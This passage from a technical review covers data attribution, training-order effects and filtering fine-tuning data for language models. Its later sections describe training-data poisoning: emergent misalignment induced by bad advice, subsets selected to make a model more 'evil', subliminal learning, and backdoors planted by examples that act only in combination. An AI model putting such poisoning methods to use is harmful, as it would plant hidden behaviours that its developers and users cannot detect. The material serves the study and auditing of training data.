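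Results from real yeast data are similar. *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* (Rijal, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) used data from about 100,000 yeast strains, each grown in 18 environments. Its model uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of an input. In simulations with four-way interactions, the model beat linear and pairwise models when 100 variants affected the trait, but was about as accurate as a linear model when 300 did.

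On the real growth measurements, Rijal and colleagues' model beat the linear model and matched a pairwise model restricted to variants that earlier work had identified as causal. Knowing which variants mattered was therefore about as useful as having a more flexible model. Rijal and colleagues suspected that the amount of data was limiting their model. Arcadia Science's *Cross-trait learning with a canonical transformer tops custom attention in genotype-phenotype mapping* (2025) reports substantially better accuracy on the same yeast data after adding standard transformer components, so the model's design also limited its accuracy.

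A nonlinear model can predict better than a linear one even when items do not interact. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, neural networks beat linear models even without genuine epistasis, because of the same correlations between variants that cause phantom epistasis. Randomising the training data prevents this, but a curved outcome scale can still favour a nonlinear model.

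### Choosing a model for a given number of runs

Fitting a datamodel takes very little compute compared with training the models, so it makes sense to fit several kinds to the same runs and compare them on unseen subsets. The comparison should include an additive model with a ridge penalty, because an unpenalised one can make any alternative look good.

The number of runs per possible pair is a rough guide to which model will work. With fewer than about 0.2 runs per pair, an additive model is the safest choice, and merging units may be more useful than adding interaction terms. For example, 100 runs are too few for the 4,950 pairs among 100 groups, but merging those into ten groups leaves only 45 pairs, or about two runs per pair. With about one run per pair, a quadratic or kernel model becomes worth trying. In the 24-group task, the tensor models did only slightly better than the kernel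 at one run per pair, but much better at two. Tensor models are most promising when there is reason to expect chains of facts and interchangeable sources.

As with additive scores, some of the test runs should carry out the planned deletion itself.

Several signs suggest that a datamodel has overfitted or that the runs do not support its predictions:

- **The normalised error on unseen subsets is above 1.** The model is then worse than predicting the average. This happened to every datamodel that Heidari and colleagues fitted to 32 outcomes in a test of eight prompt examples about coin flips.
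- **Adding terms makes predictions worse.** The cubic model did worse than the quadratic one at 256 and 512 runs, and also in both of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons above.
- **Repeated fits to the same runs disagree.** In the Sport–Music experiment, averaging eight fits from different starting points raised R² from 0.668 to 0.719, while choosing the best of the eight lowered it to 0.616. The validation set was probably too small to identify the best fit.
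- **Predictions are good for random subsets but poor for planned removals.** The sparse cubic model had this problem in the 24-group task.
- **The strongest interactions change when the model is refitted to a random half of the runs.** Such interactions need confirmation from new training runs before anyone relies on them.

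## Accounting for the order of training

The outcome function v(S) treats the training data as a set, so it ignores order. Order does not affect the result for a strongly convex model trained to convergence, because the model always reaches the same minimum. But a large language model often sees each document only once, and developers often hold some data back for a later stage, such as fine-tuning. The outcome then depends on the order of the examples, and an example's effect can depend on what came before and after it.

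Averaging the outcome over random shuffles makes it a function of the set of training examples, independent of their order. That average is the right quantity for someone who will shuffle the data again, but it may not describe a finished model that saw its data in one particular order. No one can try every order, since even 24 groups of examples have about 6 × 10²³ possible orders.

### Two steps on a quadratic loss

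Suppose a model is a single number θ that starts at 0, and its loss on an example with value x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient is θ − x, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves θ halfway to x. Example A has the value 2 and example B has the value −2. The outcome in the table is the final θ.

| Training sequence | Final θ | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | |
| B only | −1 | |
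| A, then B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A and B in one batch | 0 | 0 |

The sign of the interaction depends on which example comes first. Its average over the two orders is zero, so an experiment that reshuffled the data for every run would find no interaction, however many runs it used.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, sets out the general derivation. A step on A with learning rate η moves the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L_A(θ). The gradient for B at the new parameters is then

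∇L_B(θ′) ≈ ∇L_B(θ) − ηH_B∇L_A(θ)

where H_B is the Hessian of B's loss. For a quadratic loss this is exact. The two steps together change the parameters by

−η(∇L_A + ∇L_B) + η²H_B∇L_A

The first part, the sum of the two examples' separate effects, is the same in either order. The second part is a cross term, which multiplies the gradient of the earlier example by the curvature of the later one. It is η²H_B∇L_A if A comes first and η²H_A∇L_B if B comes first. Because the cross term is proportional to η², halving the learning rate divides it by four, but only halves the separate effects.

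Most language models are trained with optimisers such as AdamW, which add a second source of order effects. These optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so an example's gradient keeps moving the parameters for several steps after the example is processed. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that over a typical window of 16 steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 by the end and the last has a weight of 0.100. Swapping two examples near the end of training can therefore change the result in proportion to the learning rate η rather than η², even if the loss has no curvature.

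Sweeney also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At the lowest of three learning rates, comparing one run per mixture gave a gap with the opposite sign from the average gap 16.5% of the time. At the highest, this happened 43.7% of the time. By Sweeney's formula, detecting the average gap with 80% power would take about 8 shuffles per mixture at the lowest rate and about 170 at the highest. The gaps were tiny, at most 0.0016 nats.

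Order can matter far more than that. LeDoux trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs. With a new shuffle in every epoch, its accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. It reached 99.5% within 659 epochs when every epoch used the same order. This was true of two different orders, one of which was itself a random shuffle. This is an extreme case, because the model had very little data and saw the same sequence hundreds of times. In an easier version that used 26.5% of the pairs, fixed orders only made learning about 20% faster.

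### Simulating a training run with Simfluence

Guu and colleagues designed Simfluence to answer questions about both the choice and the order of training examples. The user specifies a training sequence, and a simulator predicts the loss on a test example after every step. The simulator gives each training example i a multiplicative factor Aᵢ and an additive factor Bᵢ. With one example per step,

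loss after the step = Aᵢ × (loss before the step) + Bᵢ

For larger batches, the simulator adds up the factors of the examples in the batch. If every Aᵢ is 1, each example changes the loss by the same amount wherever it appears. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions are special cases of this additive version.

When Aᵢ differs from 1, the effect of an example depends on the current loss, and so on everything that came before. Two examples that each halve the loss take it from 100 to 50 and then to 25, so whichever comes second contributes half as much. Applying the formula twice gives the interaction for any example i followed by any example j:

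interaction = (1 − Aⱼ) × (fall in loss from i alone)

Suppose the loss starts at 100, and one example halves it while another lowers it by 20. If the halving comes first, the loss goes from 100 to 50 to 30, a fall of 70, which is the sum of the separate effects. If the halving comes second, the loss goes from 100 to 80 to 40, a fall of only 60. The interaction is then 10, and a positive interaction in the loss means the examples are redundant.

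The final loss can depend on the order of training only if at least one example has an additive factor in addition to its multiplicative one. If two examples each only halve the loss, a loss of 100 ends at 25 in either order. Their effects add exactly when the outcome is the logarithm of the loss, so the redundancy in this case comes from the outcome scale.

To estimate the factors, Guu and colleagues recorded test losses during earlier training runs and fitted a ridge regression. Each training example has to appear at least twice, but they used 20 to 60 training steps per example. They fine-tuned language models on three tasks, with 32 runs in each setting, using 20 to fit the simulator and 10 to test it. The table covers two tasks, COPA (choosing a plausible cause or effect) and RTE (judging whether one text implies another), with a tuning method that changes only a few parameters. The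 error is the mean squared error in the predicted loss over all steps, and the rank correlation compares predicted and actual final losses across test examples.

| Simulator | COPA error | COPA correlation | RTE error | RTE correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, estimated from gradients | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Additive factors only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative factors only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
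| Both | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Much of the improvement over TracIn came from using measured losses instead of gradients, since the method in the second row is also additive. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters, the full simulator's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and in one setting a simulator with only multiplicative factors did better.

These tests do not isolate the effect of order, because each run used a different random subset as well as a different order. The correlation also compares how test examples rank within a run, so a simulator could do well just by learning that some test examples always end up with a lower loss than others.

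The interaction formula gives zero if the first example has no effect alone, so the simulator cannot represent two examples that have an effect only in combination. Guu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns "Paris is in France" and later "France is in Europe", which together may teach it that Paris is in Europe even if neither does so alone. The simulator also cannot handle training examples absent from the earlier runs. It ignores the learning rate and the optimiser's state, and it predicts the same future loss for any two models with the same current loss on the test example.

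### Removing an example from one step

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measure an example's effect within one particular run. They ask how the final test loss would change if the example were missing from step s and every later batch stayed the same. For a run that ends with parameters θ_T, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ η_s ∇fᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g

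Here g is the example's gradient at step s, ∇f is the gradient of the test loss at θ_T, and H_k is the Hessian of the batch loss at step k. Each bracket shows how one later step changes the shift that the example caused. The two-step example has one bracket, equal to 0.5, so A contributes 0.5 to the final θ if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes last.

An ordinary influence function depends only on the final model, so it gives identical copies of an example the same score regardless of when they appeared in training. In Wang and colleagues' estimate, later examples reduce an earlier example's score most when their gradients are similar to its gradient. For example, an early document about quantum computing loses much of its influence if many similar documents follow it.

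These scores reflect order, but they are still additive for group removals because they come from a first-order approximation. When A comes before B, A's score is a contribution of 0.5 to the final θ and B's is −1.5, for a total of −1. Together they actually moved θ by −0.5, and the difference between these two values is the interaction in the table.

The approximation also becomes less accurate over a long run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the effects of actually removing data from single training steps. The original formula assumes plain gradient descent, and adapting it to AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. For a fine-tuned Llama model, the adapted scores had a correlation of 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but 0.28 at the highest. Errors also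 grew with the number of steps remaining after the removal, so scores for the earliest data are the least reliable.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* divides credit one step at a time. At each step, it shares the change in test loss among the examples in that batch. To second order, an example with gradient g contributes

−η ∇fᵀg + (η²/2) gᵀH_f G

where G is the sum of the gradients in the batch and H_f is the curvature of the target. A negative value means that the example lowered the loss. The first term is the idealised TracIn score, and the second includes interactions with the rest of the batch.

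Because G covers only one batch, two copies interact in this formula only if they are in the same batch. If the model has already learned their shared content from a copy in an earlier batch, the second copy has a smaller gradient and gets less credit. Like those of idealised TracIn, the scores add up to the total change in loss over the run, though only approximately, and they do not predict the result of training on a subset. In tests on GPT-2, the error for a single step was less than 10% with the first-order formula and less than 4% with the second-order one, so interactions within a batch seem fairly small.

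### Scores that change size or sign

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* also tracked how much each source helped GPT-2 predict a mathematical text. General web pages helped during the first few iterations, when the model was presumably learning basic grammar and vocabulary. Their contribution then became negative and eventually settled near zero.

Wang and colleagues found that the influence of training data went through three phases in a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Data from a short period at the start had a very large influence on the final model. Data from the long middle period had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. The influence scores for early data are the kind that Deng and colleagues found least accurate, but a separate experiment supports the pattern. Choosing training batches carefully only in the first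 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout.

The clearest evidence that an example's influence can change sign during training comes from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. The example "dog" at first helped it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals, but became harmful once the network had to tell mammals from birds. They found the same pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and measured the loss throughout training. When they removed an example only for short periods, the damage was greatest in the period when its estimated influence peaked.

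They found similar changes in Pythia language models, using the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues. Opening and closing brackets and quotation marks helped the model predict each other early in training, but this soon reversed. For tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, their influence on each other began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. These Pythia results are estimates made at saved checkpoints, without retraining. In a small language model, however, giving such patterns more weight just as the ability to continue them began to form sped up learning more than doing so earlier.

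Lee and colleagues warn that adding up an example's influence over a whole run can hide how that influence changes during training. An example that lowers the loss by 0.3 early and raises it by 0.3 later has a total influence of zero, the same as one that never had any effect.

The timing of influence seems to be partly a regular feature of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of text contribute most and least at each stage of Pythia's training. The broad pattern was similar across starting parameters and data orders, except in one run where learning failed. Changing the data order may have altered the pattern slightly more than changing the starting parameters did.

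A score from a finished run is therefore a poor guide for choosing what to train a model on next. Matlin and colleagues propose defining the value of a change to the data relative to the current checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and the amount of training left.

### Separating order from composition

To measure the effect of order, one can fix the set of examples and shuffle it. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, did this for three language models and three language pairs. In each setting, they drew ten random subsets of the training data and fine-tuned on ten shuffles of each. They then split the variance in translation quality:

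total variance = average variance within subsets + variance between subset averages

The part within subsets, which the paper attributes to the order of training, was 53% to 90% of the total with 100 training examples and 65% to 94% with 500.

The highest figures give no evidence that the choice of subset mattered. An average of ten runs still varies by chance, so the formula would assign about 9% of the variance to composition even if every subset were equally good. Subtracting a tenth of the variance between shuffles from the variance between subset averages corrects for this, if both variances are unbiased estimates. Random subsets of one dataset also tend to be similar, so these results do not show that removing a deliberately chosen group of examples would matter less than reshuffling.

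The opposite comparison fixes the order and changes the set. Deleting an example from a list moves all the later ones forward and changes their batches, which mixes the two effects again. Leaving its place empty, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this. A full test of a group's removal combines both comparisons:

1. Choose several orders of the full dataset.
2. For each order, train with the group and again with its places left empty.
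3. Repeat some runs with the same data and order but different starting parameters, to measure the remaining seed noise.

Suppose training in one order gives an accuracy of 0.70 with the group and 0.50 without it, and training in another order gives 0.60 and 0.58. The group adds 0.20 in the first order and 0.02 in the second, an average of 0.11. If the difference between orders exceeds the variation between random seeds, the group's effect depends on order, and a single score cannot describe it.

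Studies of curricula, which present data in a planned order, need a similar control because curricula often change which data is used too. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and retrained. Training on the shuffled data worked better than training on a random sample of the full dataset, which suggests that the selection helped. Training on it in the original order worked better still, which suggests that the order also helped.

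Even when the set of training examples is fixed, it may be unclear which aspect of their order matters. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted text by measures of linguistic difficulty, but this also changed when the model saw each source, so the experiment could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source timing. One way to separate them would be to shuffle documents within each source while keeping the schedule of sources the same.

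If training has only a few stages, treating each group in each stage as a separate item also turns the problem back into one about sets. The earlier methods for fitting datamodels and finding interactions then apply. For example, ten groups and three stages give 30 items. Runs that differ only in the last stage can share a checkpoint, which saves most of the compute. Matlin and colleagues also suggest continuing training from several checkpoints to test how the value of the same data changes.

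## Deciding which data to remove or keep

To remove an unwanted behaviour, people often use attribution to score every training example, then delete the highest-scoring ones and retrain. No other deletion of the same size would work better if the scores are accurate and the examples' effects are additive. But when effects are not additive, the remaining examples may make up for the deleted ones and leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

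### The most influential subset

The most influential subset is the set of at most k training examples whose removal changes a chosen target the most after the model is refit. Trying every set is impractical. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking them at one microsecond each would take about 200 days.

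The usual shortcut is to rank examples by their individual effects and remove the top k. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu et al., 2024) proves that this can fail even in linear regression, where one can compute every leave-one-out effect exactly.

One cause is what statisticians call masking, where examples hide each other's influence (this is unrelated to masking a token's loss). Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 60% of its answers. Documents A and B are copies, and either one is enough to produce 50 of those percentage points. Documents C and D add 5 points each. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so a ranking by the effect of removing each document alone puts C and D first. Deleting C and D lowers the rate to 50%, whereas deleting A and B would have lowered it to 10%.

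Copies in a regression are rarely such perfect substitutes, but removing them together can still have a large effect because of the loss of curvature described earlier. Hu and colleagues derive a formula in which removing two copies has 2.02 times the effect of removing one if each supplies 1% of the curvature in the relevant direction, and 11 times the effect if each supplies 45%.

Cancellation is the opposite problem, where removing two examples has less effect than removing one of them. An example is a straight line fitted by least squares to the points (−2, 10), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 10). The aim is to lower its prediction at x = 0.5 as far as possible by removing up to two points.

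| Points removed | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | |
| (2, 10) | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| (−2, 10) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| (2, 10) and (−2, 10) | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| (2, 10) and (1, 0) | −4.2 | 8.2 |

The two end points have the largest separate effects, which add up to 6.0. Removing both lowers the prediction by only 4.0, less than removing (2, 10) alone. The pair whose removal lowers the prediction most includes (1, 0), even though removing that point by itself raises the prediction.

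### Refitting after each removal

A better method removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates all the effects and repeats. In the five-point example, it removes (2, 10) first. Removing (1, 0) would then lower the prediction by a further 3.7, while removing (−2, 10) would raise it by 0.5, so the method removes (1, 0) next and finds the best pair.

Hu and colleagues prove that this works for pairs with cancellation in their regression setting, provided that the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. Clusters of copies can violate that condition. In the example with four documents, the method removes C first. Removing A or B alone still has no effect, so the method, which cannot undo a wrong choice, removes D next.

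In experiments on concrete strength, a small classification task and handwritten digits, refitting beat a single ranking at every subset size, both on average and on most test examples. The digits experiment used a small neural network and approximate influence scores averaged over five trained models. But refitting takes much more compute, since removing k examples one at a time takes k rounds of training.

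### An exact solution for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig solve the problem exactly when the target is a single least-squares coefficient, such as the estimated effect of a treatment. They first adjust the treatment and the outcome for any other variables and hold the adjusted values fixed. Let xᵢ be the adjusted treatment for observation i, and rᵢ its residual (the gap between its adjusted outcome and the fitted line). Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by

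(sum of wᵢ over S) / (T − sum of cᵢ over S)

where wᵢ = xᵢrᵢ, cᵢ = xᵢ² and T is the sum of all the cᵢ. The top and bottom of this fraction are each additive, but the fraction is not. Removing an observation with a large cᵢ shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of everything else in the set.

The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect and picks the k observations with the highest values of wᵢ + ηcᵢ. It then replaces η with the actual effect of removing those observations, and repeats until the choice stops changing. For example, suppose T = 10, k = 2 and all the other observations have negative wᵢ:

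| Observation | wᵢ | cᵢ | Effect of removing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | 0.114 |
| C (a copy of B) | 0.8 | 3 | 0.114 |
| D | 1.0 | 1 | 0.111 |

With η = 0, the algorithm picks A and D, whose removal lowers the coefficient by 2.2/8 = 0.275. With η = 0.275, B and C score highest, at 1.625 each, and removing them lowers the coefficient by 1.6/4 = 0.4. With η = 0.4, the choice stays the same, so 0.4 is the maximum reduction. If we had refitted after each removal, we would have removed A first and then B or C, lowering the coefficient by only 0.33.

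The algorithm always matched exhaustive search in more than 10,000 simulations of each type of small dataset. It takes less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 observations from a million.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In two trials, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. For the Mongolia trial, they found the best set of each size to remove, both for raising the estimate and for lowering it. For raising it, removing observations one at a time did almost as well as the exact method, though it increasingly chose different observations. For lowering it, the best set changed abruptly at one size. The one-at-a-time method could not revise its earlier choices, and it did progressively worse than the exact method as the sets grew.

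In most of the other datasets, the simpler method came close to the maximum effect but often picked different observations. It may be good enough for judging how fragile an estimate is, but less reliable for deciding which data are responsible. The exact method does not extend to neural networks in general, because their outcomes lack this ratio form.

### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee describe trying to filter ordinary assistant habits out of a language model. They started with the open model OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and mid-training. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a focus on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of OLMo's own fine-tuning data.

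They chose seven behaviours that differed before and after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

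Four kinds of method scored every document for each behaviour. A language-model judge rated the text, and a probe (a simple classifier) tested the model's internal activations for the behaviour. A third method compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was EK-FAC, the influence function approximation.

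Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of documents, and in a second pass 25%, then retrained from the same starting model. They compared this with removing the same number of documents at random. Most filters did no better than random removal, and refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. A probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, so the model scored like the mid-trained one on every behaviour.

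Removing 10% of all documents did not reduce how often the model used phrases that validate feelings, which is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the bold markers from the training text also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Rosser and Lee also used the judge's scores to remove increasing amounts of data for one behaviour, presenting both sides. The behaviour declined as the dataset shrank, but no faster than under random removal. The experiment did not test rescoring, because the judge's ratings depend only on a document's text and do not change when other documents are removed.

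### A test with known harmful data

Poor scoring methods could explain these failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on data where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each filter removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

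| Filter | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

Misalignment dropped by a third after filtering the data with EK-FAC, but removing half the data at random produced most of that drop too. Without the random comparison, the whole drop would seem to be due to EK-FAC.

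The number of harmful examples left does not fully determine the misalignment rate. EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation method, but the resulting model was misaligned about twice as often. If each harmful example contributed equally and the harmless ones had no effect, random removal would have roughly halved the rate, to about 9.4%. The actual rate was 13.94%, perhaps because some harmful examples could replace others, or because the harmless examples had been lowering the rate.

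The judge and the probe can find harmful advice when it makes up half of the data and is easy to recognise. It is less certain whether they can find the causes of a vague habit, such as presenting both sides.

### Four explanations for a failed filter

Suppose fine-tuning raises a behaviour from 10% to 50% of answers, and filtering out the top-scored 10% of documents barely changes that rate. This result has at least four possible explanations, which imply different outcomes from training on a small part of the data.

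| Explanation | After removing the top-scored 10% | After training on a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A few documents are responsible, but the scores missed them | About 50% | Depends on which documents are included |
| Every document has a small additive effect | 46% | 14% |
| Many documents can replace one another | About 50% | About 50% |
| The starting model already has the behaviour, and fine-tuning brings it out | About 50% | About 50%, even with unrelated data |

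Removal alone can hardly distinguish these. Rosser and Lee used 100 questions per behaviour. If each answer counts as a yes or a no, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 46% can't be reliably distinguished from 50%.

Training on one category of data at a time was more informative. A model trained only on coding problems still developed most of the behaviours, and so did one trained only on reasoning and science problems. The tendencies to use formatting and to validate feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. Coding problems are unlikely to contain much political opinion or emotional support, so the behaviours do not seem to depend on a few documents about those subjects. Very different documents had much the same effect, as one would expect if the data are substitutable.

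This does not rule out small additive effects from every document, because a large enough set of coding problems would have them too. A better test is to train on smaller and smaller random samples. If the effects add, the behaviour should shrink in proportion to the data, but if the documents are redundant, it should stay almost constant until little data is left.

For refusal, by contrast, the top-scored documents seem to teach something that coding problems do not. When Rosser and Lee added the top-scored 25% to the coding data, the model began refusing, and it refused more often than the model trained without the top 10%. Similarly, in Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, a model that had refused to help modify a handgun illegally began to comply after training on preference data in which the preferred answers sometimes went along with such requests. The model kept refusing when trained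 without the flagged examples.

### What the model already knew

Rosser and Lee think most of the behaviours were already present after mid-training, as parts of one or more assistant personas. On this view, fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like data brings out a persona along with all its habits.

They tested this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, " and, separately, by counting only its usable answers. Both changes made it behave more like the fine-tuned model. The changes closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but a sizeable gap remained for formatting, refusal and validating feelings. In another test, they cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

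The persona explanation therefore does not account for the model's tendency to validate feelings. Fine-tuning seems to have taught that behaviour, yet filters could not remove it. Redundant documents or poor scores may still explain why the filters failed.

Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, a safety lab, commented that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data. If so, filtering only the fine-tuning data leaves many possible substitutes in the earlier stage. Rosser and Lee had already repeated some experiments starting from the model before mid-training, with four times as much fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better in these experiments, especially for validating feelings at 10%. But models that scored lower on the behaviours were often worse assistants too, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker training overall.

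Other readers were less convinced. One found in a quick replication that removing bold markers from the right documents did reduce bold text in the answers. That reader measured bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, perhaps because the questions were different. Another suggested that whatever triggers a persona may be spread through the text in ways that neither people nor filters can recognise. One of the researchers, replying to another comment, agreed that the study has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text did show large effects from filtering at that stage.

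### Training on the removed part

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from comparing a model trained without some of the data to a model trained on that data alone. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored each example with influence functions. Every result is an average over 12 runs, with four initialisations and three data orders.

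| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All examples | About 45% |
| All except a random 20% | About 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| A random 5% | Slightly above 45% |
| A selected 5% with high scores | Up to 60% |
| A selected 5% with low scores | About 20% |

The scores contain useful information, because two selections of the same size produced very different models. But removing the top fifth lowered the misalignment rate by only five points. A random 5% of the data was enough to produce the full effect, so the 80% left after filtering contained plenty of data that could replace what was removed. Additive effects cannot easily explain this, because the original model was rarely misaligned, and adding up the effects of 20 such random parts would give a rate far above 100%.

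The scores were less useful for other models. The rank correlation of the scores between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects, whereas it was 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

Training on a selected part of a dataset can also have more effect than training on all of it, because the selection leaves out data that work against the behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), from FAR.AI and other organisations, trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest influence could make the model much more "evil", as scored by a language model, than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about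 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with the selected part.

This result does not by itself demonstrate an interaction. If harmful examples have positive effects and harmless ones have negative effects, an additive model also predicts that a selected subset will have a larger effect than the full dataset. Removing the top-scored examples substantially reduced misalignment in these experiments, presumably because the harmless half could not replace them. The experiment by Paulo and colleagues is better evidence of redundancy because all its examples contained bad advice.

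Kowal and colleagues also used their scores to decide what to keep. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that a simple activation-based filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Adding the other 95% to this subset barely changed the benchmark score, though some of those conversations might have worked just as well in its place. Pairwise terms can help select a small set with fewer near-copies.

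Attribution scores need checking in each new setting. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, 2026) studied models that pick up a preference for an animal from number sequences written by a model with that preference. They sorted the sequences by score, divided them into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. This is a fairer comparison than removing different amounts of data, because every model is trained on the same amount.

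For Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs, the effect fell almost steadily from the highest-scoring part of the data to the lowest. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of sequences reproduced the full effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants. For OLMo 3 7B, scores for whole sequences were almost useless, except for dogs. If a filter fails in such a setting, that is not evidence that the data is redundant, because the scores may be wrong.

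### A procedure for filtering

These experiments suggest a way to filter data that also helps to explain a failure:

1. **Score the data.** Put near-copies and paraphrases into one unit, so that they cannot mask each other. Compute the scores with the model to be retrained, and first check that the method can find known harmful data in a test mixture.
2. **Remove a small share.** Delete the highest-scoring few percent and retrain from the same starting model with several seeds.
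3. **Compare with random removal.** Retrain without a random selection of the same size, matched for length if possible.
4. **Rescore and repeat.** Recalculate the scores using the retrained model. This can reveal an example whose substitute has just gone, although it cannot undo an earlier mistake. The scores must come from a method that uses the model, not only the text.
5. **Train on the removed part alone.** Also train on a random part and on the lowest-scoring part, both of the same size.

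Five rounds with three seeds each take 30 training runs, 15 on the filtered datasets and 15 on the random ones, and step 5 adds nine more. If one round is chosen because it had the lowest rate, repeating its training with a few new seeds can show whether that rate was luck.

| Removing the top-scored data | Training on the removed part alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works much better than random removal | Strong effect | The behaviour depends mainly on these data |
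| Works little better than random removal | Stronger effect than a random part | The scores are useful, but other data can replace what was removed |
| Works no better than random removal | Strong effect, but so does a random part | Almost any of the data can produce or bring out the behaviour |
| Works no better than random removal | Weak effect, as does a random part | The scores are poor, or many small effects add up |
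| Works much better than random removal | Little or no effect | The removed data need other data to have their effect |

In the second case, removing more data and rescoring is worthwhile. In the third, further filtering of the same dataset is unlikely to help. Training on unrelated data can then show whether the starting model already had the behaviour. If it did, the data to examine are from an earlier stage of training.

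## Auditing data that act only in combination

Filtering may have failed on OLMo 3 because the remaining data could replace what the filters removed. Data can also interact in the opposite way, appearing harmless when used alone for training but changing a model when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found marked examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows mainly when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

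### Number lists that teach a model to answer in German

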